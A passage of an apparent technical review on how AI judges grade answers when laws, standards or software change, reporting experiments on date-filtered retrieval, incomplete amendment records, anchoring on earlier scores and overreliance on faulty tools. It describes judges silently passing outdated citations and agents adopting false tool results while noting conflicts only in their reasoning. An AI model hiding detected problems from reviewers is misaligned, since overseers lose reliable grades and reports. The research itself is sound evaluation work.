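| Recent amendment | GPT-5.1 | 40% | 47% | 83% | 83% |
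| Recent amendment | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 24% | 63% | 83% | 87% |
| Older version, one provision | GPT-5.2 | 50% | 47% | 73% | 73% |
| Older version, one provision | Claude Opus 4.5 | 35% | 64% | 81% | 79% |
| Older version, one provision | DeepSeek v3.2 | 37% | 40% | 44% | 50% |
| Older version, several provisions | GPT-5.2 | 43% | 39% | 62% | 57% |
| Older version, several provisions | Claude Opus 4.5 | 26% | 64% | 79% | 74% |
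| Older version, several provisions | DeepSeek v3.2 | 27% | 30% | 45% | 39% |

Date-filtered retrieval did best in every row. Web search helped the Claude models a lot, but GPT-5.2 did slightly worse with it than from memory alone.

Many of the questions have a yes-or-no answer, so a model can be right by luck. Answering from memory, GPT-5.1 reached the right conclusion 40% of the time but never got full marks for its reasoning. The marks for applying the right version of a rule matter more for a judge. On the recent-amendment questions, GPT-5.1 earned full marks for this 14% of the time from memory, 17% with web search and 73% to 75% with the date filter.

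Some of the gain over memory comes from the instructions. The prompt told models to rely only on the legal texts provided and to refuse if these were insufficient, but the memory condition included no texts. Claude Opus 4.5 refused 25 of the 113 single-provision questions in that condition and at most one with the date filter. GPT-5.1 never refused in the memory condition, so refusals can't explain its improvement.

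The comparison with web search also doesn't isolate the effect of the date filter, because the date-filtered systems searched a clean collection of statutes instead of the open web. To test the filter alone, Prior and colleagues removed it on some of the questions and kept the rest of the system. They report a substantial drop in accuracy but don't give its size. The French result is better evidence on this point, because the prompts differed only in whether they used the current text of an article or the version in force on the relevant date.

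Web search worked less well for older law. Prior and colleagues divided the historical questions at 30 October 2014 and scored answers from 0 to 1. With web search, models scored about 0.20 to 0.24 higher on the more recent questions. In the other conditions, the differences were small and not statistically significant. Prior and colleagues think search engines favor newer pages and therefore return current law. Fewer pages may also have been written to explain the older law, and the experiment doesn't separate these explanations. Either way, a judge that relies on open web search will probably be least reliable on the oldest cases.

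### Why the wrong version cost so little in Thai court cases

*NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) measured a much smaller loss. The researchers drew 1,670 cases from the decisions of three Thai courts and gave 13 downloadable models the facts and the sections the court had relied on. Each model received the sections once as they stood on the day of the decision and once as they stand today. A panel of AI judges then scored the answers from 0 to 10 with the Thai Bar Council's grading rubric.

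In one case, an insured woman died without a spouse, children or parents, and her sister claimed a lump sum from the Social Security Fund. The court refused in 2014 because the relevant section of the law did not list siblings as heirs. An amendment added them in 2015. A model reached the same result as the court when it was given the old text, but wrongly awarded the sister the money when it was given the current text.

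In most cases, the version of the law made a less clear-cut difference. Reading the current text lowered the average score by only 0.25 points on the 759 cases in which a cited section had since changed. It fell by 0.79 points on the 424 cases that cited repealed law, for which there was no current text to supply. Scores stayed almost the same on cases whose law had not changed.

The Thai result differs from the French and German results mainly because of how the researchers chose the questions. The French and German tests kept only questions whose answer depends on which version of the rule is used. The Thai test started from court decisions and counted a case as amended if any section it cited had changed, whether or not the change affected the dispute. In 331 of the 759 amended cases, only the wording had changed. For example, a section on divorce now divides property between "each spouse"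 instead of between the man and the woman, and the shares stay equal. Reading the current text caused no loss in these cases. In the other 428, the rule itself had changed and the loss was 0.45 points.

Even 0.45 is small, partly because the researchers selected cases that apply at least three provisions, so one outdated section left much of the law intact. The models were also fairly weak. The best of them, Muse Glimmer 30B, averaged only 5.8 with the right text. It had the largest loss on repealed law, at 1.35 points, and shared the largest loss on amended law. A more capable judge may therefore lose more from an outdated text than the averages suggest.

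The French figures cover cases where the version of the rule decides the answer, while the Thai figures average over a mix of disputes. A developer who looks only at the average could easily miss the problem. In the amended cases, having the right version raised agreement with the court from 57.6% to 59.2%, but a judge with the wrong text would still misgrade every case like the sister's.

Such cases will come up often if a test uses old court decisions. Akarajaradwong and colleagues checked 156,650 Thai decisions and found that 51% cite law that parliament has since amended or repealed. Newer material is less affected. They built an earlier test from the 2024 text of the Civil and Commercial Code, and two years later 2.3% of the test's citations no longer matched the current law.

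Two more of their findings apply to judges. First, an amendment's length is a poor guide to its importance. In one of the cases, a buyer lost a protection because an amendment to the Bankruptcy Act replaced "the two preceding sections" with "Section 115", so a developer can't safely skip small edits when updating a collection. Second, checking section numbers doesn't catch the use of the wrong version. In the cases with a changed rule, the current text barely altered which sections the models cited, but their scores fell by almost half a point.

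Akarajaradwong and colleagues also let the models search for the law. A program enforced the date, so the models could not choose which version they got. Compared with searching an index of current law, this setup raised average scores by 0.11 points on amended law and 0.47 on repealed law. Models that rarely used the search tool gained nothing, so a judge is better off with a search that always runs than with one it can skip.

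### Old and new texts in one collection

A less strict alternative to the date filter is to keep every version and have the search favor newer ones. Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *HOH* with changing facts from Wikipedia, such as a basketball player's team. Their search engine held old and new versions of the same articles, and they used 10,000 questions about current facts.

Without a preference for newer pages, the top five results included an outdated document for 88% of the questions and a current one for 87%. Adding the preference lowered the share with an outdated document to 50%, but it also lowered the share with a current one to 70%. A score that balances relevance against age can exclude the right page as well as the wrong one. A date filter avoids that trade-off if the dates are correct.

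Ouyang and colleagues then gave three models the correct passage along with either an irrelevant or an outdated one. They included the current date and each passage's date in the prompt and told the models to prioritize the newest information. The table shows how often the models answered correctly.

| Model | Correct and irrelevant passage | Correct and outdated passage |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93% | 83% |
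| Llama 3.1 8B | 90% | 68% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 80% | 56% |

Changing the order of the passages didn't solve the problem. Llama 3.1 70B did better with the newest passage first (90% vs. 75%), but Qwen 2.5 7B did better with the oldest first (70% vs. 42%). When a search returned only an outdated passage, the models gave more harmful answers than when it returned nothing useful, because they stopped expressing uncertainty.

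These are small models from 2024, and current ones would probably lose less. The findings about search are more likely to still apply, since they don't depend on the model that reads the pages. Telling a judge to prefer the newest text would also be wrong whenever the question concerns an earlier year. For a question about the French rate for 2018, the newest version of Article 219 is equivalent to the outdated passage and shouldn't be in the prompt.

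### Transitional provisions and yearly amounts

A date filter can return the version in force and still miss the rule that applies, because amending laws often contain transitional provisions, which keep an old rule in effect for some people or for some time. Bae (2026) studied a South Korean example in *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records*. Since 1 January 2015, a company has had to stay below certain revenue ceilings to count as a small or medium enterprise. But the amending decree let companies that had qualified under the old rules keep their status until 31 March 2018. A judge that looks up the ceilings in force in March 2017 would wrongly say that such a company had lost its status. The exception is in the decree's closing provisions, which Korean lawyers call addenda, and not in its main text.

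Bae wrote the rules as a computer program and compared its results with the status that 1,677 listed companies disclosed in their annual reports. For the 2015 to 2017 financial years, the program matched 83% to 86% of the disclosures without the transitional provision and 89% to 90% with it. Using the wrong year's revenue ceilings mattered much less: applying the 2025 ceilings to all the earlier years changed the size test's agreement by only half a percentage point. The disclosures are the companies' own assessments and may contain mistakes, but they are independent of Bae's reading of the law.

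A date alone is not enough to find all the relevant provisions. Bae listed the provisions needed to decide a company's status and tested several ways of retrieving them. Filtering the statute by date found only 16% of them because it returned a single article, and a judge that retrieves just "the statute in force" would do the same. A search that also followed references to the decree and its annexes, and added any addenda still in effect, found everything on the list, but only 29% of what it returned was on the list. Bae wrote the list and the search program in the same session, and the search found 91% of a longer list.

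A judge that finds the addenda can still misapply them, because Korea's official consolidated text keeps every past addendum at the end, including expired ones. When grading an answer about a company's status in 2020, the judge will see the 2014 exception in the current decree and has to read its end date to know that it no longer applied.

It is also unclear whether another sentence in the 2014 addendum denies these companies a further three-year grace period after March 2018. The companies' disclosures support the stricter reading in 130 of the 189 cases where the two readings differ, and Bae found no court decision or official interpretation that settles the question. An AI judge could therefore have every relevant text and still be wrong to fail an answer.

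Bae also had four language models write the program from different selections of the law, and no selection worked best for all four. For companies covered by the exception in 2015, Claude Opus 5.5's programs matched 93.5% of the disclosures when the selection included the addenda, but only 34.8% when it contained just the main provisions from the right date. Some other programs reached the right result without the addendum by applying the ordinary grace period. They were right by luck, as an AI judge's grade can be, because the wrong rule gives the right status for only a few years.

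US income tax shows why a filter should not use the publication date. Each autumn, the tax authority issues a document called a Revenue Procedure with the amounts for the following tax year. When someone files a 2019 return in April 2020, the latest document already contains the amounts for 2020. Bae tested eleven tax years and found that taking the latest document before the filing date gave the wrong one every time, while matching the tax year each document covers always gave the right one. The start and end dates in the filter therefore have to show when the facts that a text governs occurred, which may differ from when the authority published the text or when it formally took effect.

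### The wrong level of government

The German tenancy rule is federal law, but many legal questions also depend on state law. In *GPBAM*, Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues (2026) collected 81 practice cases for the German state examination in public law and listed the provisions cited in the reference solutions. Of these provisions, 38.7% were state law. A search of federal law alone could find at most 54.2% of the cited provisions. Adding Bavarian law raised this limit to 91.3%.

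Actual searches fell far short of that limit, with the best one finding 24% of the cited provisions among its fifty passages. Surprisingly, this did little harm to the models' essays about the cases. Automatic retrieval raised essay scores by at most 4.1 points out of 100, while supplying the text of the cited provisions raised them by two to six points. Models that could recite statutes from memory also tended to write better essays, and the marks covered spotting issues and building an argument as well as quoting the law.

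The limit on the search also applies to a judge, but its effect may not be as small as it was on essays. A judge that checks an answer only against federal law will find nothing to support a correct citation of Bavarian law, and it might treat the citation as an error. A judge needs the same warning that Zubaer and colleagues gave the writing models in their prompt, that state law might be missing and that a provision's absence doesn't mean it is inapplicable.

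An amendment can also be in a different document from the provision it changes, and a search for similar wording may return only one of them. *Structure and Lineage Evidence for Vietnamese Statutory Article Retrieval on DRiLL* (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) tested a search of Vietnamese statutes that also used information such as whether two articles belong to the same law and whether one cites or amends the other. The retrieval score rose only from 71.8% to 72.9%. This information doesn't establish when an amendment took effect, so it can't replace the date filter, and records of which text amended which may have gaps.

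### Building old versions by machine

The date filter needs the full text of a rule for every period, but parliaments usually pass instructions for changing a text, as the Bundestag did for Section 574b. Someone has to apply these instructions to produce the new version, which is called consolidation. Where no official consolidated versions exist, developers may be tempted to have a language model write them.

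Present evidence suggests this is risky. Bae cites an earlier study from 2025, also led by Prior, in which language models got only half of single consolidation steps for German statutes exactly right. If errors in successive steps were independent, a section amended five times would come out exactly right about 3% of the time. Some errors, such as a misplaced comma, may be harmless, but the Bankruptcy Act example shows that a few words can change the rule, and a judge has no way to detect a machine's mistake in its "official" text.

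Older, rule-based software may do better than language models where lawmakers draft amendments in a regular form. *Towards an Automatic Consolidation of French Law* (2023) describes Legistix, a program that automated 93% of the consolidation operations previously done by hand. Some of the remaining instructions were ambiguous even to a human reader. The two figures come from different countries and measure different things, so they don't prove that rule-based software is better. A cautious developer would use official versions where they exist and have a person check the rest before an AI judge relies on them.

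### Medical rules and software documentation

Some fields don't need old versions of the rules. German hospitals may bill for certain procedures only if they meet a minimum number of cases per year. Bae compared programs written from the current rules with programs written from the rules that applied on the relevant date. The two scored the same on 7,845 past decisions about hospitals, because the current text still states the earlier years' thresholds. In such a field, the judge can safely use the latest document as long as it reads all of it. If a search returned only the paragraph with this year's threshold, the judge would wrongly apply that threshold to earlier years.

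Clinical guidelines and reviews more often replace earlier advice outright. For a question about a treatment given in 2015, a judge would need the latest guidance published before the treatment, but an ordinary search could easily return something newer or older. The PubMed test by Vladika and colleagues used no date filter and scored answers only against the latest verdict, so it doesn't show how much a filter would help.

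With software, the relevant date is often a version number. The Python library pandas removed a function called `DataFrame.append` in version 2.0. An answer that uses the function is correct for a project that still runs version 1.5, even if someone asks the question today. A judge that reads only the current documentation would fail it. The filter therefore has to compare the project's version with the versions in which a function exists:

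first(f) ≤ n < removed(f)

Here n is the version that the project uses, first(f) is the version that introduced function f, and removed(f) is the version that removed it. If the question doesn't state a version and comes with no project files, the judge has to assume one and should state that assumption in its reasons.

The evidence for software documentation is indirect. Documentation sites often keep nearly identical pages for successive versions side by side, much like the mixed Wikipedia collection of Ouyang and colleagues. An unfiltered search will therefore probably return the wrong page often, though how often is unknown. If the code is safe to run, the judge can install the project's version of the library and test the answer there instead of choosing between pages.

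## What judges do when the amendment record is incomplete

An amendment record lists when each text replaced the one before it, and a date filter needs this list to select the version in force. These records often have gaps, because official consolidated texts lag behind new amendments and programs that extract replacements from documents miss some. A document with no listed replacement looks current, so a record that lacked the 2025 change to Section 574b, for example, would show the handwritten-signature version as still in force.

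A judge could make up for a gap in the amendment record by reading the documents. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, tested whether judges do this. They gave each judge an answer citing an outdated document, the text of that document and its replacement, and an amendment record from which they had deleted the replacement. Judges that had spotted the outdated citation from the texts alone usually missed it when they were also given the record.

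Shah and colleagues first tried the test on Indian rules for rooftop solar power. An AI pipeline extracted a record of 186 changes from 111 documents. Of 34 entries the researchers checked at random, five were not changes. The record also had no entry for 3 of the 14 replaced clauses used in the final test. People reached a different outcome from the answer key on 18 of 60 cases. The key failed its quality checks, so the researchers based their findings on internet standards, where the publisher keeps its own record of changes.

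### Four answers to grade

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) publishes the internet's technical standards as numbered documents called RFCs, and an index lists which RFC replaced which. Shah and colleagues drew 48 replacements from this index, all simple cases in which exactly one still-current RFC had replaced the older one.

One case is the protocol mail servers use to pass on email. Klensin's *Simple Mail Transfer Protocol* (2001) (RFC 2821) was the standard until October 2008, when Klensin's *Simple Mail Transfer Protocol* (2008) (RFC 5321) replaced it. RFC 5321 was still current in the October 2026 index the researchers used. The IETF has already approved a further version, according to its *Protocol Action* notice, so this record will soon need another entry.

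Every question is about which document specifies a named subject as of a given date, and every answer cites one document. The table shows the four kinds of answer.

| Answer | Document cited | Date in the question | Correct grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated citation | RFC 2821 | After October 2008 | Fail |
| Current citation | RFC 5321 | After October 2008 | Pass |
| Old citation at an earlier date | RFC 2821 | Before October 2008 | Pass |
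| Decoy | RFC 6810 | After September 2017 | Pass |

The old citation is correct at the earlier date because RFC 5321 did not exist yet. A judge that objects to old documents without comparing dates will mark the citation wrong.

The decoy uses a different pair of documents, in which the newer one updates the older one without replacing it. Bush and Austein's *RPKI-Router Protocol* (2017), or RFC 8210, describes version 1 of a protocol that delivers routing-security data to routers. RFC 6810, which describes version 0, remains in force. A judge that objects whenever it sees a newer document on the same subject will fail the decoy.

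For each answer, the judge saw the titles, dates and abstracts of both documents. The researchers removed any sentence from the abstracts that named the other document or said that one had replaced the other, so the judge usually had to infer the replacement from what was left.

Sometimes very little of the amendment record was left. Koodli's *Mobile Networks Considerations for IPv6 Deployment* (RFC 6342, 2011) replaced RFC 6312 after one month because of a publishing error. In the prompt that Shah and colleagues printed, the two documents have the same title and abstract. The judge has to infer from these matches and the later date that RFC 6342 replaced RFC 6312.

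### Scoring the reason as well as the verdict

Each judge returned a verdict and a list of findings. Each finding named a document and gave one reason from a fixed list, for example that a later document had replaced it or that the answer misstated its content. Shah and colleagues counted a catch only if the judge named the cited document and gave replacement as the reason. On a correct answer, they counted a false alarm if the judge called the document replaced or not yet published.

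Counting every objection would have changed the results. When given both texts but no amendment record, Gemini 3.1 Pro raised some objection to 22 of the 48 current citations, but it never called any of the cited documents out of date. The researchers suspect that the question caused these objections, because it names the old document's title while the answer cites a document with a different number. In an earlier pilot, where Gemini was given only the citation, it objected to all 24 outdated citations but gave the right reason for only 11.

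The researchers also compared the judges with a plain lookup, a program that flags every document the record lists as replaced. With a correct record, the lookup catches all 48 outdated citations and raises no false alarms, so a judge that only matches it adds nothing to this check.

With the correct record, Gemma 4 26B, a model with downloadable weights, caught 47 of the 48 outdated citations, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 caught them all. The record also reduced false alarms on the decoys, from between 6 and 9 per judge to 4 for Claude and none for the others. A correct record helps a judge, but a test that supplies one can't show whether the judge is reading the documents or copying the record.

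### What happened when entries were missing

Shah and colleagues then deleted half of the replacement entries at random. The judge saw a line giving the status "in force" for each document whose entry they had deleted. The lookup catches none of these 24 outdated citations. The table shows how many each judge caught from the texts alone and with the same incomplete record presented in four ways.

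| Judge | Texts alone | "In force" | "No replacement recorded" | Labelled an unverified note | With a warning about gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 18 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 24 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

When shown the "in force" line, every judge missed some errors it had caught without the line, and none caught any new ones. Gemini and Claude caught the outdated citation of RFC 2821 from the texts but accepted it after seeing the line, while GPT-5.5 caught it both times.

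Of the judges' 77 misses with the "in force" line, 75 were passes with no finding, so a person reviewing the grades would have had no reason to look at those answers again. The other two misses were Claude's, and in both it objected to the answer's content. If the grades were used as a training reward, they would reward outdated citations wherever the record had a gap.

The researchers repeated the test with a second random selection of deleted entries, in case the result depended on which ones they had deleted. The number of replacements caught fell from 22 to 4 for Gemini, from 24 to 10 for GPT-5.5, from 19 to 12 for Claude and from 17 to 0 for Gemma. Twelve of the 24 deleted entries had also been in the first selection, so the second added only 12 new cases. Across the 36 distinct replacements in the two selections, the catch rate fell by 81 percentage points for Gemini, 61 for GPT-5.5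 and Gemma, and 31 for Claude.

This is strong evidence that the drop is real for these judges, but weak evidence about which judge is best. In the pilot, which used different deletions, Claude kept 10 of the 11 catches it had made from the texts.

### Warnings restore the catches and the false alarms

Changing the wording for a replaced document from "in force", which is false, to "no replacement recorded", which is true, helped judges catch few additional errors. With only 24 cases, the test can't rule out a small benefit, but the change clearly did not solve the problem.

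The other two presentations helped much more. One kept the "in force" line but labeled it as an unverified note from an automated tagger. The other warned that the record was incomplete and that a document listed as in force might have been replaced. Both presentations brought GPT-5.5 and Claude back to at least their text-only level, and the warning did nearly the same for Gemini. Claude had only eight catches to recover, so its improvement was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Gemma remained well below its text-only level.

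False alarms returned as well. The next table shows how many of the 48 decoys each judge wrongly called replaced.

| Judge | Texts alone | "In force" | Labelled an unverified note | With a warning about gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 8 | 0 | 10 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 | 4 | 9 | 7 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 6 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Shah and colleagues think that the warned judges went back to relying on the texts instead of weighing them against the record. They argue that a judge weighing both would have no reason to flag more decoys, since the record was right about those. That argument is too strong, because the judge couldn't know which entries were missing and had good reason to trust every "in force" line less. Still, the warned judges' numbers returned to roughly the text-only level, which fits their interpretation.

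Whether a warning is worth including depends on how many entries are missing. If a record lacks 5% of replacements and GPT-5.5 behaves as it did in this test, the warning would help it catch about three more of every 100 answers that cite replaced documents, but would also add about 17 false alarms for every 100 correct answers that cite documents like the decoys. The test removed half of the entries, which makes the warning look better than it would with a nearly complete record.

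Another option is to keep the record out of the judge's prompt. A program would flag the replacements that the record lists, and the judge would separately grade from the texts alone. Based on the first set of deletions, this would catch 47 of the 48 outdated citations with Gemini, 47 with GPT-5.5, 41 with Claude and 37 with Gemma. With the warning, the judges caught 46, 47, 41 and 29, respectively. The separate check would therefore help Gemma most, but it would also bring back Gemma's six false alarms on decoys.

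The silent passes might also have come from the reply format, which gave judges no way to report that the record and the texts disagreed. After seeing the main results, the researchers added a reason code for this disagreement and repeated the "in force" test. Gemini used the new code on 14 of the 24 outdated citations, Gemma on 3, GPT-5.5 on 2 and Claude on none.

Reporting a conflict did not count as catching an outdated citation, and Gemini caught none of the 24 with the code, compared with one without it. The 14 conflicts it reported would still be useful because a person could check them, and it used the code on only one correct answer. With the warning, Gemini found more of the outdated citations (22), but it also raised six false alarms on decoys. The researchers tested only one wording of the code on one set of deletions, so a developer would have to test it on their own judge.

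### Why a high catch rate can mislead

Qwen 2.5 32B, an open-weight model in the pilot, caught 42 of the 48 outdated citations from the texts, one fewer than Gemini caught in the main test. But Qwen also flagged 43 of the 48 old citations when the question was set at an earlier date and the citations were still correct. It flagged nearly every old citation, whether or not a replacement existed on the date in the question.

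Subtracting one rate from the other makes the difference plain:

discrimination = catch rate on outdated citations − false alarm rate on the same citations at an earlier date

Qwen's discrimination was −2 percentage points, while Gemini's was +92 on the 24 replacements it judged in the pilot. Qwen's false alarms fell from 43 to 5 when the researchers added two worked examples to the prompt, one of which showed a correct answer receiving a pass. In the main test, when judging from the texts alone, Claude raised three false alarms on these earlier-date answers and the other three judges raised none.

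A judge that compares dates properly can still find replacements by a method that works only on some collections, such as matching titles. In 33 of the 48 pairs, the old and new documents had nearly identical titles, and each judge caught at least 29 of these from the texts. Of the other 15, GPT-5.5 caught 13, Gemini 11, Claude 7 and Gemma 2. Every decoy the judges flagged also had nearly the same title as the newer document.

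The judges therefore seem to treat a document's similarity to an earlier one as evidence that it replaces the earlier one. This works fairly well for RFCs, which often repeat the title and much of the abstract of the document they replace. It would also work for successive versions of Section 574b. But an agreement that amends a contract may look nothing like the contract, so a judge that did well on RFCs could easily miss the amendment.

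Some of the flagged decoys are also debatable. All four judges flagged the citation of RFC 6810. The index lists that RFC as in force, but someone asking which document specifies the protocol might reasonably want version 1 instead of version 0.

### Why the judges followed the record

Shah and colleagues offer three explanations. The judges may have trusted the record because nothing in the prompt suggested it was incomplete. They may have given too much weight to a short, explicit line just before the instructions, whereas they had to infer the replacement from two abstracts. Or they may have treated the line as part of the question, like a fact stated in an exam problem, rather than as evidence to check.

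The first explanation fits the results best. Calling the line unverified or warning about gaps restored most catches for three judges, even though the line was as short and as close to the instructions as before. But a judge that had taken the line as fact might also stop doing so when told it was unverified, so the test can't distinguish the first explanation from the third.

One case suggests that difficult inference was only part of the problem. RFC 7142 is titled "Reclassification of RFC 1142 to Historic", so the judge could see the change of status in the title. Gemini caught the outdated citation of RFC 1142 from the texts, but passed it when the record listed RFC 1142 as "in force".

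Gemini's use of the conflict code suggests that it often detected the disagreement and followed the record anyway. But offering the code may have prompted Gemini to check for conflicts, so it might have detected fewer without the code.

*Who Verifies the Tools?* (Jeffries, 2026) further supports the first explanation. Jeffries studied a research assistant for a historical archive. One search tool returned at most 20 documents and began its output with "Found 20 document(s)", even when 4,772 matched. Three AI judges checked 30 false answers based on outputs that left out search limits, the total number of matches or the uncertainty of an estimate. They accepted the false answers in all 90 verdicts, but rejected them in all 90 when the output stated the missing information.

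The judges in that experiment could not have known about the missing documents, whereas Shah and colleagues' judges had both texts. In a second experiment, Jeffries gave judges false answers written by AI agents and, separately, the missing facts. Judges who were asked whether the tool output supported the answer still accepted 61% of the answers. Judges who had the same facts but were asked whether the answer was correct accepted none. Judges who were asked about correctness without being given the facts accepted 98%. A developer therefore needs to state the limits of a record and ask whether the answer is correct, not just whether the record supports it.

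### Limits of the test

The drop in errors caught was measured on 36 distinct replacements from one collection. The judges read only abstracts, and each error involved a document that another had entirely replaced. The test did not cover amendments to a single sentence, such as the change to Section 574b, or chains of several replacements.

Random deletion also doesn't reflect the gaps in real records. A record is more likely to lack last month's amendments than those from ten years ago, and a judge is least likely to remember recent ones from training. But some judges may have known from training that RFC 5321 replaced RFC 2821, so a text-only catch may have relied partly on memory.

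An AI assistant from Claude's developer drafted the analysis plan and wrote the test software. This is a smaller concern, because the correct answers came from the publisher's index and all judges received the same prompts. Newer judges may behave differently. The researchers released their software so that developers can run the test themselves.

### When the judge sees an earlier score

A judge may also see a grade from another judge or from its own earlier run. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) tested whether this changes the new grade. Eight models scored 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. In one condition, the prompt described the text as a revision and included an attempt number and a random earlier score that was always below 4.

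Seven of the eight judges gave lower scores when they saw an earlier score and an attempt number. The drops ranged from 0.03 points for Llama 3.3 70B to 0.71 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, whose pass rate fell by 22 percentage points. Some deference to a real earlier score would be reasonable, and the judges did not know that this one was random. The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of the score, because the judges saw the attempt number with it.

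Kapetanovic and colleagues then used 441 messages that people had labelled for compliance with content rules. An older classifier had labelled 222 of them wrongly. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of these errors when it judged the messages without seeing the classifier's label, but only 11.3% when it saw that label. When the researchers gave GPT-4.1 wrong labels for the messages that the classifier had labelled correctly, its accuracy on them fell from 76% to 68%.

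An instruction to disregard the earlier result prevented the average loss of accuracy on the labelled messages, but it didn't reduce the drop in scores on the one text where the researchers tried it. Shah and colleagues' warning may have worked better because it described a specific defect in the record and the judge could check the texts.

This matters when a developer regrades old answers after a rule changes. If an answer that accepted the tenant's email failed under the old version of Section 574b, showing the judge that earlier grade could lower the new one. The developer can avoid this by leaving earlier grades out of the prompt.

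### When a tool returns a wrong result

A source can mislead a judge with wrong entries as well as missing ones. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models as AI agents, which call tools while working on a task. They replaced correct tool results with plausible wrong ones. In web searches, the wrong answer was often one that used to be true, such as Olaf Scholz being chancellor of Germany.

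The table shows how often the models adopted the wrong result, both overall and on tasks they had solved correctly without the tool.

| Tool | Adopted overall | Adopted on tasks solved without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Summaries by another model | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Running code | 35.5% | 33.5% |

The first column overstates the problem for web search, because a model should prefer a search result to its memory when a fact may have changed. The second column is better evidence of excessive trust. Four stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4, still adopted the wrong search result on 33% to 40% of the questions they had answered correctly without searching. *When Tools Silently Lie* (2026) found a similar weakness in agents that analyse data. Their success rates, normally 0.92 to 0.99, fell by 0.26 to 0.39 when tools returned corrupted results.

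In the search and code tests, only 4.2% of the final answers that adopted a wrong result warned the user about a problem. Yet in the code runs where one Qwen model adopted a wrong result, its reasoning mentioned a conflict 96% of the time and the correct value 64% of the time. As with Gemini's silent passes, a model may have detected a problem even when its final answer doesn't mention one.

Labels and instructions helped these models less than they helped most of Shah and colleagues' judges. Labeling search results as having low reliability reduced adoption of false results from 75% to 70% across six models, and telling the models to verify conflicting results with further tool calls had the same effect. One likely reason is that these models could check a false result only against their memory, while the judges of RFCs could read both documents.

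*Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) tested models that checked code for security flaws with the help of notes from an analysis program. The models tended to accept false assurances that the code was safe, but often investigated false alarms and rejected them. Instructions did not reliably make the models less trusting. Checking each note against the code in a separate model call helped one model, but the benefit for a second was smaller and uncertain. An "in force" line is also an assurance, so a missing replacement may be harder for a judge to catch than one listed by mistake.

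Models do not defer to every source they receive. Shah and colleagues cite research in which judges often ignored a wrong reference answer. How a result reaches the model can also make a large difference. Yang and colleagues' models adopted 40% of the wrong calculations when they ran the code themselves, but only 2% when a user supplied the same outputs. For web search, the adoption rate was about the same either way. Shah and colleagues put the record directly into the prompt, so their figures may not hold for a judge that calls a lookup tool itself.

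## When the retrieved source contradicts what the judge remembers

Suppose the search works and the judge receives the current text of Section 574b, which lets a tenant object by email. If the judge learned the old rule in training, looking up the law helps only if the judge follows the retrieved text over its memory. Otherwise, it will still mark an answer wrong for saying that the email was enough.

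A judge may also make the opposite error, trusting an outdated copy of the Civil Code even though it remembers the current rule. It makes the same kind of error if it trusts an amendment record with a missing entry or a misleading source that the graded answer cites.

The judge can't easily tell whether the retrieved text or its own memory is outdated, because in both cases it sees only that the two disagree. If it always believes one over the other, it will be wrong whenever the one it believes is outdated. A developer therefore learns little from how often models follow their sources without also knowing how often they follow wrong ones.

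### Judges that keep to their memory

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, tested whether thirteen judges follow a reference answer that contradicts what they remember. They used 1,000 questions each from NQ-Open (a version of Natural Questions), SciQ (school science) and PopQA (mostly questions about who did something), plus 452 from FreshQA. For each question, they paired the true reference answer with a false one and had GPT-4o write an answer to match each. The judge then graded each answer against each reference. A judge was right if it passed the answer that matched the reference it was given and failed the other, even when that reference was false.

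In "random swaps", the false reference was an answer to some other question in the dataset. One such reference gives Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book* as Bing Russell instead of Shere Khan. In "plausible swaps", GPT-5 made up a believable wrong answer, for instance that Iceland consists of a series of glaciers instead of volcanoes. The measure is the accuracy gap:

accuracy gap = accuracy with the true reference − accuracy with the false reference

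A judge that always follows the reference has a gap of zero. The table gives the gap in percentage points for eight of the judges. The first four columns of figures are for random swaps, and the last shows each judge's largest gap on any dataset with plausible swaps.

| Judge | NQ-Open | SciQ | PopQA | FreshQA | Largest, plausible swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 33.4 | 59.8 | 13.5 | 26.2 | 13.2 |
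| GPT-4o | 37.3 | 48.7 | 27.1 | 32.8 | 22.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 27.2 | 41.1 | 13.0 | 24.8 | 16.4 |
| Qwen3 4B | 23.7 | 44.3 | 11.9 | 23.2 | 16.5 |
| Qwen3 4B, thinking version | 14.6 | 40.0 | 3.4 | 10.5 | 10.4 |
| Qwen3 30B | 28.9 | 49.3 | 13.0 | 28.4 | 19.1 |
| Qwen3 30B, thinking version | 7.2 | 13.8 | 1.9 | 3.8 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5 | 2.8 | 2.3 | 0.4 | 2.4 | 1.3 |

Two different mistakes can produce this gap. With random swaps on SciQ, GPT-4o passed only 14% of the answers that matched the false reference and failed 86% of the answers that matched the true one. It seems to have required answers to agree with both the reference and its memory, so it failed most of them. The thinking version of Qwen3 4B, which reasons at length before it answers, made the opposite mistake. It passed 93% of the answers that matched the false reference but failed only 24% of those that contradicted it.

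If the judge in the tenancy question is given the new rule as its reference but learned the old one in training, a judge like GPT-4o would mark both "the email was enough" and "the objection needed a signature" wrong, while one like the small Qwen model would mark both correct. In either case, the grades wouldn't show whether the model being graded had learned the amendment.

### Is it a fundamental limitation?

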